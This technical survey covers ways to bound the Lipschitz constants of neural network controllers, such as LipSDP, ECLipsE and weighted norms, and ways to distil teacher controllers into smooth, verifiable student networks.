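These bounds are exact for one neuron. In a wider tanh layer, the method uses one slope for all neurons, so a single neuron with input near zero brings the factor back to 1. Multiplying each row of W by its own neuron's largest slope would be tighter and equally valid. For ReLU, Huang and colleagues similarly delete the row of every neuron whose input is negative throughout the region.

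For |x| on the interval from 1 to 2, the second neuron is always inactive. Deleting its row reduces the Euclidean bound from 2 to 1.41. The bound would be 1 if the method also deleted the neuron's outgoing weight. On the interval from −1 to 1, either neuron can be active, so the bound remains 2.

The bound is valid only inside the box. The intervals tend to widen from layer to layer because the calculation does not account for neurons sharing the same inputs. The method works best on small boxes, such as those ReachNN processes one control step at a time.

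### Weighted norms for control policies

Some verification methods recompute the bound after every change to the network, so they need one that is both fast and reasonably tight. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, improve the layer product in two ways, using the 1-norm. They illustrate the method on a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

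f(s₁, s₂) = ReLU(4s₁ − s₂) + 2·ReLU(−s₁ + s₂)

The 1-norm of a matrix is the largest column sum of the absolute values of its entries. It is 4 + 1 = 5 for the first matrix and 2 for the second, so the layer product is 10. This product overcounts the first neuron, which reacts most strongly to s₁, because it uses a weight of 2 for the neuron's output when the actual weight is 1.

The first improvement gives each neuron a weight in proportion to its effect on the output. A unit change in s₁ then counts as at most 4·1 + 1·2 = 6. An algorithm computes the weights backwards from the output layer, and Badings and colleagues prove that no other choice of weights gives a smaller product. The resulting product equals the largest column sum of |Aₙ|·…·|A₁|, where |A| is the weight matrix A with each entry replaced by its absolute value.

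The second improvement accounts for signs. ReLU(y) is the average of y and |y|. The y half has no activation function between the layers, so one can multiply the matrices before taking the norm, which lets positive and negative effects cancel. Here the product is (2, 1), with norm 2, and the combined bound is ½·(2 + 6) = 4. This bound is exact, because f equals 4s₁ − s₂ wherever only the first neuron is active. For |x|, the product is 0 and the bound is ½·(0 + 2) = 1, which is also exact.

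The averaging also works for tanh and the sigmoid, whose slopes lie between 0 and 1. However, the number of terms doubles with every hidden layer, from 8 for three layers to over a million for twenty.

On networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, the calculation took 0.2 seconds the first time and 0.2 milliseconds once the code was compiled. LipBaB, a solver that converges to the exact constant, returned its first bound after 0.5 seconds. That bound was on average 40% larger than the one from the faster method, and LipBaB usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a tighter bound than that method's. For one set of policy networks, LipBaB took 435 seconds on average to reach the exact constants, which averaged 0.88, compared with 1.67 for the fast bound.

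The tighter bound also made verification faster. For a linear plant with awkwardly placed unsafe regions, learning a controller and proving its 99% success guarantee took 110 seconds with the new bound, compared with 668 seconds with the plain layer product.

### Semidefinite programs

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, developed a bound called LipSDP that covers all layers in a single condition. It uses only one fact about the activation functions, which is that their slopes lie between two limits. For ReLU and tanh the limits are 0 and 1. If the input of such a function changes by v, its output change a must lie between 0 and v, which is the same as

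a·(v − a) ≥ 0

This slope constraint is enough to find the exact constant of |x|. Let x change by d, and let a and b be the output changes of the two neurons. The first neuron's input changes by d and the second's by −d, so the constraints are a² ≤ a·d and b² ≤ −b·d. The network's output changes by a + b, and

(a + b)² = 2a² + 2b² − (a − b)²
≤ 2d·(a − b) − (a − b)²
= d² − (d − a + b)²
≤ d²

The output therefore never changes by more than the input. The layer product misses this because it discards the relation between a and b.

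The proof uses each slope constraint with a factor of 2. For a larger network, a computer has to search for suitable factors λᵢ, one per neuron. LipSDP minimises ρ under the condition that

‖output change‖² − ρ·‖input change‖² + Σ λᵢ·aᵢ·(vᵢ − aᵢ) ≤ 0

for every possible combination of changes, with all λᵢ at least 0. In the real network every term of the sum is at least 0, so the output change is at most √ρ times the input change. This is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem with a matrix condition, so solvers can find its global minimum.

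LipSDP still overestimates the Lipschitz constant of some networks, partly because it ignores the biases. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1, but LipSDP gives 2. With biases of 1, the network becomes ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x + 1), which has a slope of 2 near zero, so a bound that ignores biases must be at least 2 for both networks.

The same example weakens the evidence that LipSDP's bounds are almost exact. Fazlyab and colleagues compared the bounds with the norm of the product of all weight matrices, which they took to be a lower bound on the true constant. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) this norm is 2, twice the true constant, so a bound close to the norm may still be loose.

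Of the three LipSDP variants, LipSDP-Neuron has one factor per neuron, while LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which makes it faster but gives looser bounds. LipSDP-Network adds constraints on pairs of neurons and looks like the most accurate, but its results are not valid bounds. These constraints assume that two neurons whose inputs change equally have outputs that change equally too. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the two inputs always change equally, so the program allows bounds arbitrarily close to 0, even though the function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1.

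*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) cites an earlier published counterexample on this point. Luo and colleagues' 2026 review still cites the original lemma for the set of factors, so anyone implementing the program from that review should leave out the pair constraints.

### Local slopes and the closed loop

LipSDP also gives local bounds if one replaces the slope limits 0 and 1 with the smallest and largest slopes that can occur in a region. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) does this for neural controllers. For linear plants, it also includes the equations of motion in the program, so that the program bounds how fast the next state changes in a chosen direction rather than how fast the control input changes.

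For a plant with one state, this is the constant q of the closed-loop map. An example is x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) with u = −1.2·tanh(x). Between x = −1 and x = 1, the slope of tanh lies between 0.42 and 1, so the slope of the closed-loop map lies between 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 and 1.2 − 0.504 ≈ 0.70. Hence q is at most 0.70, and deviations shrink by at least 30% per step. Bounding the plant and controller separately gives the growth factor g = 2.4 instead. The lower slope limit is essential because it guarantees that the controller responds strongly enough to correct a deviation.

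### Larger networks

The computation LipSDP requires grows with the fourth power of both the number of layers and their width, according to Xu and Sivaranjani. Splitting a deep network into blocks and multiplying the blocks' bounds reduces the computation but brings back some of the looseness of the layer product. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) instead replaces the large matrix condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones. The method has an adjustable parameter, and Xu and Sivaranjani consider its results valid only when that parameter is zero.

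ECLipsE goes through the network one layer at a time. It summarises the layers already covered in a matrix, then chooses the current layer's factors by solving a small semidefinite program that includes the next layer's weights. The split into layers is exact, but choosing the factors in sequence can give a looser bound than choosing them all together. The amount of computation grows linearly with depth and with the fourth power of width.

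A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, computes one factor per layer with a formula that does not involve the next layer, so its running time grows with the cube of the layer width. For a network that computes |x|, it gives a bound of 1.41, compared with 1 from ECLipsE.

For comparison, Fazlyab and colleagues measured these times for LipSDP-Neuron on a 9-core processor:

| Method | Hidden layers × neurons | Time |
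|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1 × 500 | 5 seconds |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 5 × 100 | 20 seconds |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1 × 3,000 | 12 minutes |
| LipSDP-Neuron, in blocks of 5 layers | 500 × 100 | 12 minutes |

In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests on random networks with 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron failed to finish within 15 minutes at 30 layers, and LipSDP-Layer failed to do so at 50 layers. ECLipsE-Fast took under 16 seconds on 50 layers of 1,000 neurons. ECLipsE exceeded a 30-minute limit at a width of 300 neurons.

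On networks where LipSDP finished, ECLipsE's bounds were close to LipSDP-Neuron's, and ECLipsE-Fast's were close to LipSDP-Layer's. On three-layer networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, all four bounds were nearly equal. Some other attempts to speed up LipSDP did worse. LipDiff, for example, which treats the problem as an eigenvalue optimisation, returned bounds 10 to 100 times the layer product on moderately sized networks.

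Xu and Sivaranjani's 2025 follow-up, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, extends the layer-by-layer approach to local constants, but *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that methods based on LipSDP generally scale much worse than the layer product. Controllers with a few sensor readings are usually small, so this matters less for them. The policy networks of Badings and colleagues have 384 hidden neurons. Judging by the times above, LipSDP-Neuron should handle networks of this size in well under a minute.

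### Why sampled slopes are not enough

Sampling slopes is easy for any network, but the largest slope found can be far below the true constant. For u = −20·tanh(5s₁), the largest slope at s₁ = −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 is about 2.7 in magnitude, while the true constant is 100. A proof based on 2.7 would bound the output error from a measurement error of 0.01 at 0.027, but the actual error near s₁ = 0 is almost 1.

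Taking more samples solves the problem for a network with one input but not for one with many. This neuron's slope exceeds 50 on about 9% of the interval from −2 to 2. If a controller with six inputs were steep only where every input lay within such a 9% band, about one random sample in two million would land in that region. An attacker who can calculate the network's gradient may find it much sooner.

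Some published estimates of the Lipschitz constant are not guaranteed to be upper bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues note this about a method based on randomly sampled gradients. Xu and Sivaranjani left SeqLip, another common method, out of their comparison for the same reason.

Sampled slopes are still a useful check on a supposed bound, because a correctly calculated slope above it proves the bound wrong. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), a single sample between 0 and 1 exposes the error in LipSDP-Network.

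### Which bound to use

| Purpose | Suitable bound | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Layer product | It is cheap enough to recompute at every training step, and its gradient shows which weight changes reduce it. |
| Comparing finished controllers | LipSDP-Neuron, with the steepest sampled slope | The true constant lies between the two numbers. |
| Verification over a small region | Interval refinement, or LipSDP with local slopes | Both exclude slopes that cannot occur in the region. |
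| Verification that recomputes the bound often | Weighted norms with averaged activations | The bound takes less than a millisecond for a typical controller and holds for all inputs. |
| Networks with dozens of layers | ECLipsE, or ECLipsE-Fast if the layers are wide | The cost grows only in proportion to depth. |

Two published values of L are comparable only if they use the same norm, region and method. For |x| alone, the methods above give 1, 1.41 or 2, and for the tanh neuron, changing the region changes the bound from 100 to 0.018. A difference in norm is easier to correct. If each of n readings can be wrong by up to e, the error has a Euclidean length of at most √n·e, so multiplying a Euclidean bound by √n makes it valid for the maximum norm. For the linear controller u = −3s₁ − 4s₂, this converts the Euclidean bound of 5 to 7.07, slightly above the exact maximum-norm value of 7.

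Even when all three agree, the controller with the smaller bound may have the larger true Lipschitz constant. In a collision-avoidance task, Badings and colleagues' fast bound averaged 6.06 for one set of policy networks and 5.25 for another. LipBaB placed the average true constant between 1.89 and 3.66 for the first set and between 3.17 and 3.62 for the second, so either set could have the larger average.

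## Choosing the teacher and the states on which to copy it

Before training a student, an engineer has to choose a controller to copy and the states at which to query it. Both choices limit what training can achieve.

### What makes a good teacher

Model-based controllers and networks trained by reinforcement learning have different drawbacks as teachers. A model-based controller needs good equations of motion. Model-predictive control (MPC), a common type, solves an optimisation problem at every step to plan the next control inputs, so it can be slow to query at many thousands of states. A reinforcement-learning policy is fast to query but may be very steep. For a plant with three state variables, Wang and colleagues had one controller of each kind. The trained network had a Lipschitz bound of 251 and a safe control rate of 91%, while the model-based controller, a polynomial, had a Lipschitz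 constant of 0.72 and a safe control rate of 88.6%.

The teacher must also tolerate errors in its own output, because no student copies it exactly. A teacher whose loop settles quickly has a small ρ, so the stability condition given earlier, L_u·(L·e + m) ≤ (1 − ρ)·r, allows a larger copying error m. Before training a student, one can check this tolerance in simulation by adding errors of size m to the teacher's control inputs. If the loop then becomes unsafe, a student with errors of that size will probably be unsafe too.

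### Mixing several controllers

If several controllers exist and each works well in different states, a combination of them may be a better teacher than any one alone. In the first stage of *Cocktail*, a neural network learns how to weight the experts in each state. Training works as follows:

1. The plant starts in a random initial state.
2. The weighting network receives the state and returns one weight per expert. Each weight lies between a negative and a positive limit, whose size is at least 1.
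3. Every expert computes its control input for the same state. The mixed control input is the sum of these inputs, each multiplied by its weight.
4. If the sum lies outside the plant's allowed range, the nearest allowed value replaces it. This is called clipping.
5. The plant moves to its next state. The reward is a large negative number if that state is unsafe. Otherwise, it is higher the smaller the control input is.
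6. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes weights that earned more reward than expected more likely. It penalises large changes to the network in a single update.

The weights need not add up to 1. If two experts return −5 and −3, weights of 0.9 and −0.5 give −4.5 + 1.5 = −3.

The table shows the safe control rate without measurement errors, followed by the control energy. The switching method, from earlier work, selects one expert at a time.

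| Plant | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Switching | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 85% / 94.1 | 79.4% / 97.9 | 88.4% / 94.2 | 98% / 96.3 |
| Three-variable plant | 91% / 16.6 | 88.6% / 16.6 | 96.8% / 13.5 | 98.2% / 12.7 |
| Cart-pole | 81.6% / 106.1 | 84% / 74.7 | 90.4% / 84.8 | 99% / 28.8 |

On the oscillator and the cart-pole, the mixture was clearly safer than switching. On the three-variable plant, the difference was 7 runs out of 500, which could be chance.

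It is less clear how much of the gain came from the experts and how much from further training. All three plants have a single control input. With weight limits of 1, experts that return −5 and −3 allow any mixed input from −8 to 8, including inputs with the opposite sign to both. The weighting network can therefore choose the control input almost freely within a range set by the experts. Separating the two effects would require comparing the mixture with a policy that PPO trains to choose the input directly for the same reward, and Wang and colleagues did not make this comparison.

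### Is the mixture always at least as good?

Wang and colleagues claim in Proposition 1 that their method can learn a mixture at least as good as any single expert or switching rule. One of the two parts of their proof is that mixing includes these alternatives as special cases, since a weight of 1 for one expert and 0 for the others reproduces that expert. This part is correct, and it implies that the best possible mixture earns at least as much reward as the best switching rule.

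The proof also needs training to find the best mixture. For this it relies on *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019), which proved that a variant of PPO converges to the best policy if its networks are overparametrized (have very many parameters). Wang and colleagues state that this theorem applies to their method but don't check its conditions. Even if it applies, convergence is sublinear, meaning that the remaining error shrinks more slowly than by a constant factor per update. A finite training run may therefore end with a mixture worse than one of the experts.

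The proposition also concerns reward, which combines safety and energy in one number. A policy that is optimal for this reward can still use more energy than an expert, and it can be less safe if the penalty for unsafe states is too small. On the oscillator, the mixture's average energy was 96.3, compared with 94.1 for one of the experts, although the two averages cover different sets of initial states. The proposition is best read as a reason to try mixing. The evidence that mixing worked on these plants comes from the simulations.

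### How steep is the mixture?

Wang and colleagues list no Lipschitz constant for the mixture and write that it cannot be measured. One can still bound it. Let expert i have Lipschitz constant Lᵢ and largest output Uᵢ, and let its weight have limit Aᵢ and Lipschitz constant Kᵢ. Between two states, the product of weight and output changes because the output changes, by at most Aᵢ·Lᵢ times the distance, and because the weight changes, by at most Uᵢ·Kᵢ times the distance. Clipping never increases a difference, so

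L of the mixture ≤ Σ (Aᵢ·Lᵢ + Uᵢ·Kᵢ)

The two oscillator experts have Lipschitz bounds of 35.4 and 15.1. If the weight limits are 1, the experts' outputs lie between −20 and 20, and each weight has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound for their mixture is 50.5 + 40 = 90.5. More than 40% of this comes from the changing weights. A switching rule makes the weights jump between 0 and 1, so the combined controller also jumps wherever the rule switches between experts whose outputs differ. A mixture with gradually changing weights is easier to copy.

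### A lower limit on the copying error

The earlier example of a student that cannot keep up with a steep teacher gives a general formula. If the teacher's output changes by Δ between two states a distance d apart, the student's output changes by at most L·d. The remaining difference of Δ − L·d is the sum of the student's errors at the two states at best, so at one of them

copying error ≥ (Δ − L·d)/2

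If the teacher's output changes by 20 between two states 0.1 apart and the student's Lipschitz constant is at most 50, the student's output can change by only 5, so it errs by at least 7.5 at one of the two states. For the oscillator, a control error of 1 has the same effect as the largest random push.

The formula needs only the teacher's outputs, so an engineer can apply it to pairs of sampled states before training. It also explains why one student followed the path poorly in the vehicle experiment by Al Makdah and colleagues. The expert was linear with a Lipschitz constant of 0.51, the student's constant was limited to 0.1, and the states lay in a ball of radius 2. For one pair of opposite points on the ball's boundary, 4 apart, the expert's outputs differ by 2.04, but the student's can differ by at most 0.4. The student therefore had to err by at least (2.04 − 0.4)/2 = 0.82 at one of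 these points, while the expert's largest output in the ball is 1.02.

### Teachers that jump

Some teachers are discontinuous. For example, a controller that steers a vehicle around an obstacle may pass it on the left from one state and on the right from a neighboring state. If the steering command jumps from −20 to 20, every student with a finite Lipschitz constant has a worst-case error of at least 20, because the states on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close together.

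Sampling the teacher more finely reveals such a jump. The steepest slope between neighbouring samples grows from 400 at a spacing of 0.1 to 4,000 at a spacing of 0.01, whereas for a steep but continuous teacher it levels off. After training, the jump appears as a band of large copying errors, with opposite signs on either side of the jump. A student limited to L = 50 needs a distance of 0.8 to move from −20 to 20, and one limited to L = 10 needs a distance of 4, the full width of the oscillator's safe square.

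In the middle of the band, the student's output is close to zero, so the vehicle drives straight at the obstacle. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats this averaging of distinct strategies as a separate problem from poor fitting and from unfamiliar states. More training data cannot solve this problem if the student is continuous. Suppose the vehicle passes on the left from one end of a starting line and on the right from the other. Its path changes gradually with the starting point, so from at least one point in between it must hit the obstacle or get stuck in front of it. The remedy is to change the teacher, for example to one that always passes on the same side, or to train one student per side and choose between them once, at the start of the run.

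### Grids and random samples

For a continuous teacher, one can also bound the copying error from above. The covering radius of a set of samples is the largest distance from any state in the region to the nearest sample. The argument used earlier for recorded demonstrations then gives

largest copying error ≤ largest error at the samples + (L_teacher + L_student) × covering radius

On a two-dimensional grid with spacing 0.01, the points farthest from any sample are the cell centres, which are about 0.0071 from the nearest sample. If the teacher's Lipschitz constant is 20 and the student's is 8, the added term is (20 + 8) × 0.0071 ≈ 0.2.

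The bound uses the largest error at the samples, while training usually minimises the average squared error. An average squared error of 0.01 over 160,000 samples is compatible with an error of 40 at one of them, so the largest error needs a separate check. The bound also requires a true upper bound on the teacher's Lipschitz constant. If one can only query the teacher, this constant has to be estimated from sampled slopes, so the result is only an estimate.

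A grid quickly becomes too large as the number of state variables grows. The table shows how many samples keep the added term at 0.2 if every variable has a range of 4:

| State variables | Samples |
|---|---|
| 2 | 160,000 |
| 4 | about 10¹¹ |
| 6 | about 10¹⁷ |

Random samples cover a region less evenly than a grid. In the two-dimensional example, it takes about 2 million random draws on average to put a sample in each of the 160,000 grid cells. Even then, the added term is only guaranteed to be below 0.4, because a sample may lie in a corner of its cell.

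However, random samples are useful for testing in any number of dimensions. If none of 3,000 random test states has a copying error above some threshold, one can be 95% confident that larger errors occur in less than 0.1% of the region. An attacker may still be able to steer the measurements into that 0.1%. Whichever method one uses, the samples should also cover the margin for measurement errors around the safe region.

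### Training on the teacher's own runs

When there are too many state variables for a grid, an obvious choice is to record states while the teacher controls the plant. This concentrates the samples in the states that a good controller visits most often. *Cocktail* trains the student this way, using states that the mixture visits from random starting points.

The student's small errors can lead it to states the teacher never visited, where its errors may be larger. The one-state plant x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) shows how this happens. The teacher u = −1.2x brings any state to zero in one step, so a run from x = 1 contains only the states 1 and 0. Suppose a student is exact at 1, returns 0.001 instead of 0 at zero, and has a slope of −0.1 between 0 and 0.5. Its copying error on the recorded states is at most 0.001. But in that range the closed loop follows x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + 0.001, and the state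 grows to 0.49 within 41 steps of reaching zero.

The student had nearly the right values on the recorded run but the wrong slope around it. A Lipschitz limit does not prevent this failure, because the student's slope of 0.1 is below the minimum of 0.2 that this plant requires.

The problem can occur even if the plant is stable without control. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed a family of plants and experts in which the effects of any disturbance die out exponentially, with or without the expert. Some learning methods achieve a small copying error on the expert's runs, of order ε. Yet for any method that returns a smooth student with constant L, there is a plant in the family on which the student's extra cost over H steps is at least a constant times

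the smaller of 1.05^H·ε and 1/(M·L²)

where M limits how fast the student's slope changes. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200 steps. The result covers deterministic students and those with the same random noise in every state. A tighter limit on L gives no protection here, since it raises the second term and so lets the guaranteed damage grow further.

The proof uses pairs of plants with different experts. Each expert stabilises its own plant but would destabilise the other, and the recorded runs are not enough to tell which plant is present. A student that always returned zero would be stable on both, but it would copy the expert badly.

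Simchowitz and colleagues note that the argument fails if the plant is known, because engineers can then consider only students that stabilise it. This makes the result less worrying for distillation, where engineers often have the equations of motion. They can usually also query the teacher in any state, which a fixed set of recordings does not allow. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the plant is unknown and may be unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's runs avoids exponential error growth in every case. Learning from runs that are spread widely enough over the states does avoid it.

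### Letting the student drive

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) collects training states from the student's own runs. The method comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), which tested it on steering a car in a racing game and on playing Super Mario Bros. It repeats four steps:

1. Let the current student control the plant.
2. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each state the student visited.
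3. Add these states and answers to all the data collected so far.
4. Train a new student on the complete data set.

The teacher can share control with the student in the early rounds, so that a poor student does not immediately leave the useful region of states. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the controller in round t as β(t)·teacher + (1 − β(t))·student.

On the one-state plant, DAgger would correct the flat student after one round. The student drifts through states between 0 and 0.49, the teacher labels each one with −1.2x, and the next student learns the right slope. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves a similar benefit for the much harder problem of controlling a plasma. It shows that errors can grow exponentially after training on the expert's runs alone, but only polynomially if the error on the learner's own runs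 is small.

*The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) notes that DAgger needs a teacher that can be queried in any state. Al Makdah and colleagues count this as a drawback, which it is for human experts. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), people also find it hard to give useful corrections when control keeps switching between them and the student, because the system starts to oscillate. A software teacher has neither problem, although querying a slow MPC teacher in every round can take a long time.

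For a robust student, the runs should include disturbances and measurement errors, since these lead to states that runs without them do not reach. DAgger does not give a worst-case bound like the one for a grid, because it only samples states that some student reached.

### Disturbing the teacher

A simpler method is to add noise to the teacher's control input while recording its runs. The plant receives the noisy input, but the training data contain the input the teacher computed. On the one-state plant, when noise pushes the state to x = 0.1, the teacher outputs −0.12, which shows the slope that was missing from the undisturbed run.

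Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that this prevents exponential error growth even on plants that are unstable without control. If half the runs are noisy and half are clean, the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's runs, summed over T steps, is at most a constant times

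T/σ² × copying error on the training runs

where σ is the size of the noise. The teacher must keep the loop stable, and both plant and teacher must be smooth, which means that their slopes change gradually. The noise must also stay below a limit that depends on how smooth they are. Below it, more noise helps, because the student sees more of the teacher's corrections.

The clean runs matter because noise moves the plant away from the teacher's normal path. Zhang and colleagues show that with noisy runs alone, an error of order σ⁴ can remain however much data one collects.

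In simulations of HalfCheetah, a running robot, adding noise to the teacher's control inputs worked about as well as DAgger and didn't require running the student. On the more complex Humanoid robot, it was more reliable, because DAgger can collect unhelpful states when early students perform poorly. Recording the noisy inputs as if the teacher had intended them was catastrophic at high noise levels.

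The smoothness condition excludes some common teachers. Zhang and colleagues mention that MPC does not strictly satisfy it. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studies students that choose from a finite set of control inputs, and its guarantee also requires a smooth expert and stable dynamics.

Robot-learning researchers also use action chunking, in which the student plans several control inputs at once and applies them without using new measurements. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), a common argument for action chunking is that fewer decisions leave fewer opportunities for errors to compound. Zhang and colleagues proved that it works if the plant is stable without control, but it failed badly on HalfCheetah, which is unstable without control. It therefore does not suit the unstable plants on which neural controllers are often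 tested.

For a plant with two or three state variables, a grid is usually best because it bounds the error everywhere. For larger plants, noisy teacher runs are a good start because they take little compute, and a few rounds of DAgger with measurement errors can then find states those runs missed.

### Copying into a smaller network

An early use of distillation for verification reduced the student's size rather than its Lipschitz constant. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presented R4V, a tool that removes or shrinks layers of a trained network and then trains the smaller network to copy the original, normally on the original's training data.

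They applied it to DAVE-2, a network with 82,669 neurons that computes a car's steering angle from camera images. The verifier Neurify had to prove ten properties, each stating that changing every pixel of a given image by at most 2 keeps the steering angle within 10 degrees of the correct one. On the original network, Neurify ran for an average of 5.6 hours per property and returned "unknown" every time. On a copy with five fewer layers, it proved all ten, averaging 41 minutes each.

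Shrinking the network too far made it a poor copy of the original. Verifying a version with 161 neurons took about 30 seconds per property, but its mean squared difference from the original was 0.062, compared with 0.008 for a version with 74,045 neurons that took 5,000 seconds. Shriver and colleagues recommend a binary search over network sizes for one that is accurate enough and fast enough to verify. The properties they proved concern single steering commands for images near given ones, so these proofs do not show that the car stays on the road.

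## Training the student with a Lipschitz penalty or a hard limit

Direct distillation does not control the student's Lipschitz constant. To control it, engineers can add a penalty that grows with the Lipschitz bound, or build the network so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a limit, whatever its weights. A penalty can be added to any training program, but the final bound depends on how strongly reducing the copying error favors a larger one. A hard limit holds from the first training step, but some ways of building it into the network also rule out many functions that would satisfy it.

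### Lowering two losses at once

Fan and colleagues train the student on two losses:

J_copy = average over sampled states s of (student(s) − teacher(s))²

J_lip = (L − L_target)²

The program recomputes L, the layer product, at every step. Fan and colleagues avoid minimising the usual weighted sum, J_copy + λ·J_lip, because a good weight λ is hard to find and a poor one gives a student that is either inaccurate or hard to verify.

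They compute the gradients of the two losses, g_copy and g_lip, separately. A gradient points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. The program combines the gradients into one vector d and replaces the weights θ by θ − α·d, where α is the learning rate. The choice of d depends on the inner product of the gradients:

- **The inner product is positive.** Both losses can fall together. The vector d lies along the bisector of the angle between the gradients, and its length is the average length of their projections onto the bisector.
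- **The inner product is negative and the copying error is above a tolerance.** The program removes the part of g_copy that would raise J_lip: d = g_copy − (g_copy·g_lip / ‖g_lip‖²)·g_lip.
- **The inner product is negative and the copying error is below the tolerance.** The two gradients swap roles: d = g_lip − (g_copy·g_lip / ‖g_copy‖²)·g_copy. Fan and colleagues call this reprioritisation. Without it, training would keep improving an already accurate copy and neglect the bound.

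Suppose a student has two weights, with g_copy = (2, 0) and g_lip = (6, 8). The inner product is 12, and the bisector has the direction (2, 1)/√5. The projections have lengths 1.79 and 8.94, which average 5.37, so d = (4.8, 2.4). With α = 0.01, the step lowers J_copy by about 0.096 and J_lip by about 0.48. If g_lip were ten times longer, the bisector's direction would not change, but a plain average of the gradients would point almost the same way as g_lip.

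Now let g_lip = (−3, 4), so that the inner product is −6. While the copying error is too large,

d = (2, 0) + 0.24·(−3, 4) = (1.28, 0.96)

which lowers J_copy and leaves J_lip unchanged. Once the copying error is below the tolerance,

d = (−3, 4) + 1.5·(2, 0) = (0, 4)

which lowers J_lip and leaves J_copy unchanged. "Unchanged" holds only for very small steps. In the car experiment both quantities fluctuated during training, and the bound often rose when the copying error fell.

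The program also varies the tolerance at random between 0.5 and 1.5 times its nominal value to avoid getting stuck in a poor solution. Early in training, it often accepts a new tolerance even if the student does not meet it, but it rarely does so later.

The printed pseudocode needs three corrections. It divides by ‖g‖ instead of ‖g‖² in the projections. In the example, this gives d = (−1.6, 4.8), and a step against this vector raises the copying error. The pseudocode also adds α·d to the weights instead of subtracting it. Finally, the test meant to stop training when the bound no longer falls never succeeds, because it compares the newest bound with the minimum of a list that already contains it.

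Because J_lip uses squared distance from the target, it penalises a bound of 60 as much as a bound of 140 when the target is 100, so it can push a smooth student towards being steeper. A penalty that is zero below the target avoids this. The method also needs a fast teacher. In the car experiment, the student queried the teacher at 100,000 states per update for about 300,000 updates, or roughly 30 billion queries in one run.

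### Weight decay

Weight decay adds λ times the sum of all squared weights to the training loss, so each update also shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction. This penalty lowers the Lipschitz bound because a matrix's spectral norm is at most its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the squared weights of a network with n layers add up to S, the product of the layers' spectral norms is at most (S/n)^(n/2). For three layers and S = 12, the limit is 8.

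No value of λ corresponds to a particular L, because S depends on how much larger weights reduce the copying error. Weight decay also controls the spectral norm poorly, because it penalises the Frobenius norm. A 100 × 100 identity matrix and a matrix whose only nonzero entry is 10 both have a Frobenius norm of 10, so weight decay penalises them equally, even though their spectral norms are 1 and 10.

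### Spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm before using it. With W̃ as the matrix that training adjusts, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* gives the formula

W = W̃ / ‖W̃‖₂

Every layer then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if its activation function does, and multiplying the network's output by L guarantees that the network's constant is at most L. Programs usually estimate the spectral norm by power iteration, which multiplies a vector by W̃ and its transpose in turn until the vector lines up with the direction that W̃ stretches most. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so the finished network needs an exact calculation of the norm.

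This guarantee excludes many functions that satisfy the limit. Suppose a ReLU network has one input, one output and one hidden layer, where neuron i has input weight wᵢ and output weight vᵢ. When neuron i switches on or off, the network's slope changes by |wᵢ·vᵢ|. If both layers have norm 1, these changes add up to at most 1. The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope jumps by 2 at zero. Under a limit of 1, the closest the network can get to this shape is |x|/2, and matching |x| exactly would require raising the limit to 2.

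### Trainable limits for each layer

Spectral normalisation gives every layer the same norm. *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization* (2022) lets training choose a separate limit for each layer, and Wu and colleagues adapted this method to imitation. Layer i uses the matrix

Wᵢ · softplus(cᵢ) / ‖Wᵢ‖∞

where cᵢ is a trainable number, softplus(c) = ln(1 + eᶜ) is always positive, and ‖Wᵢ‖∞ is the largest row sum of absolute values. A row sum takes much less computation than a spectral norm. The product of all softplus(cᵢ) is a Lipschitz bound for the network in the maximum norm.

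The 2022 method adds λ times this product to the loss, to make the function as smooth as possible. Wu and colleagues want a particular L, so they use

λ · max(product − L, 0)

which no longer affects training once the bound has reached L. They introduce L as a constraint, but this loss only encourages the student to meet it. If raising the bound by 1 lowers the copying loss by 0.002, a penalty with their λ of 0.001 is too weak, and the bound settles above L. Wu and colleagues compare λ to a learning rate, but it also decides whether the student reaches the target. Their results list the target for each student and not the bound it ended with.

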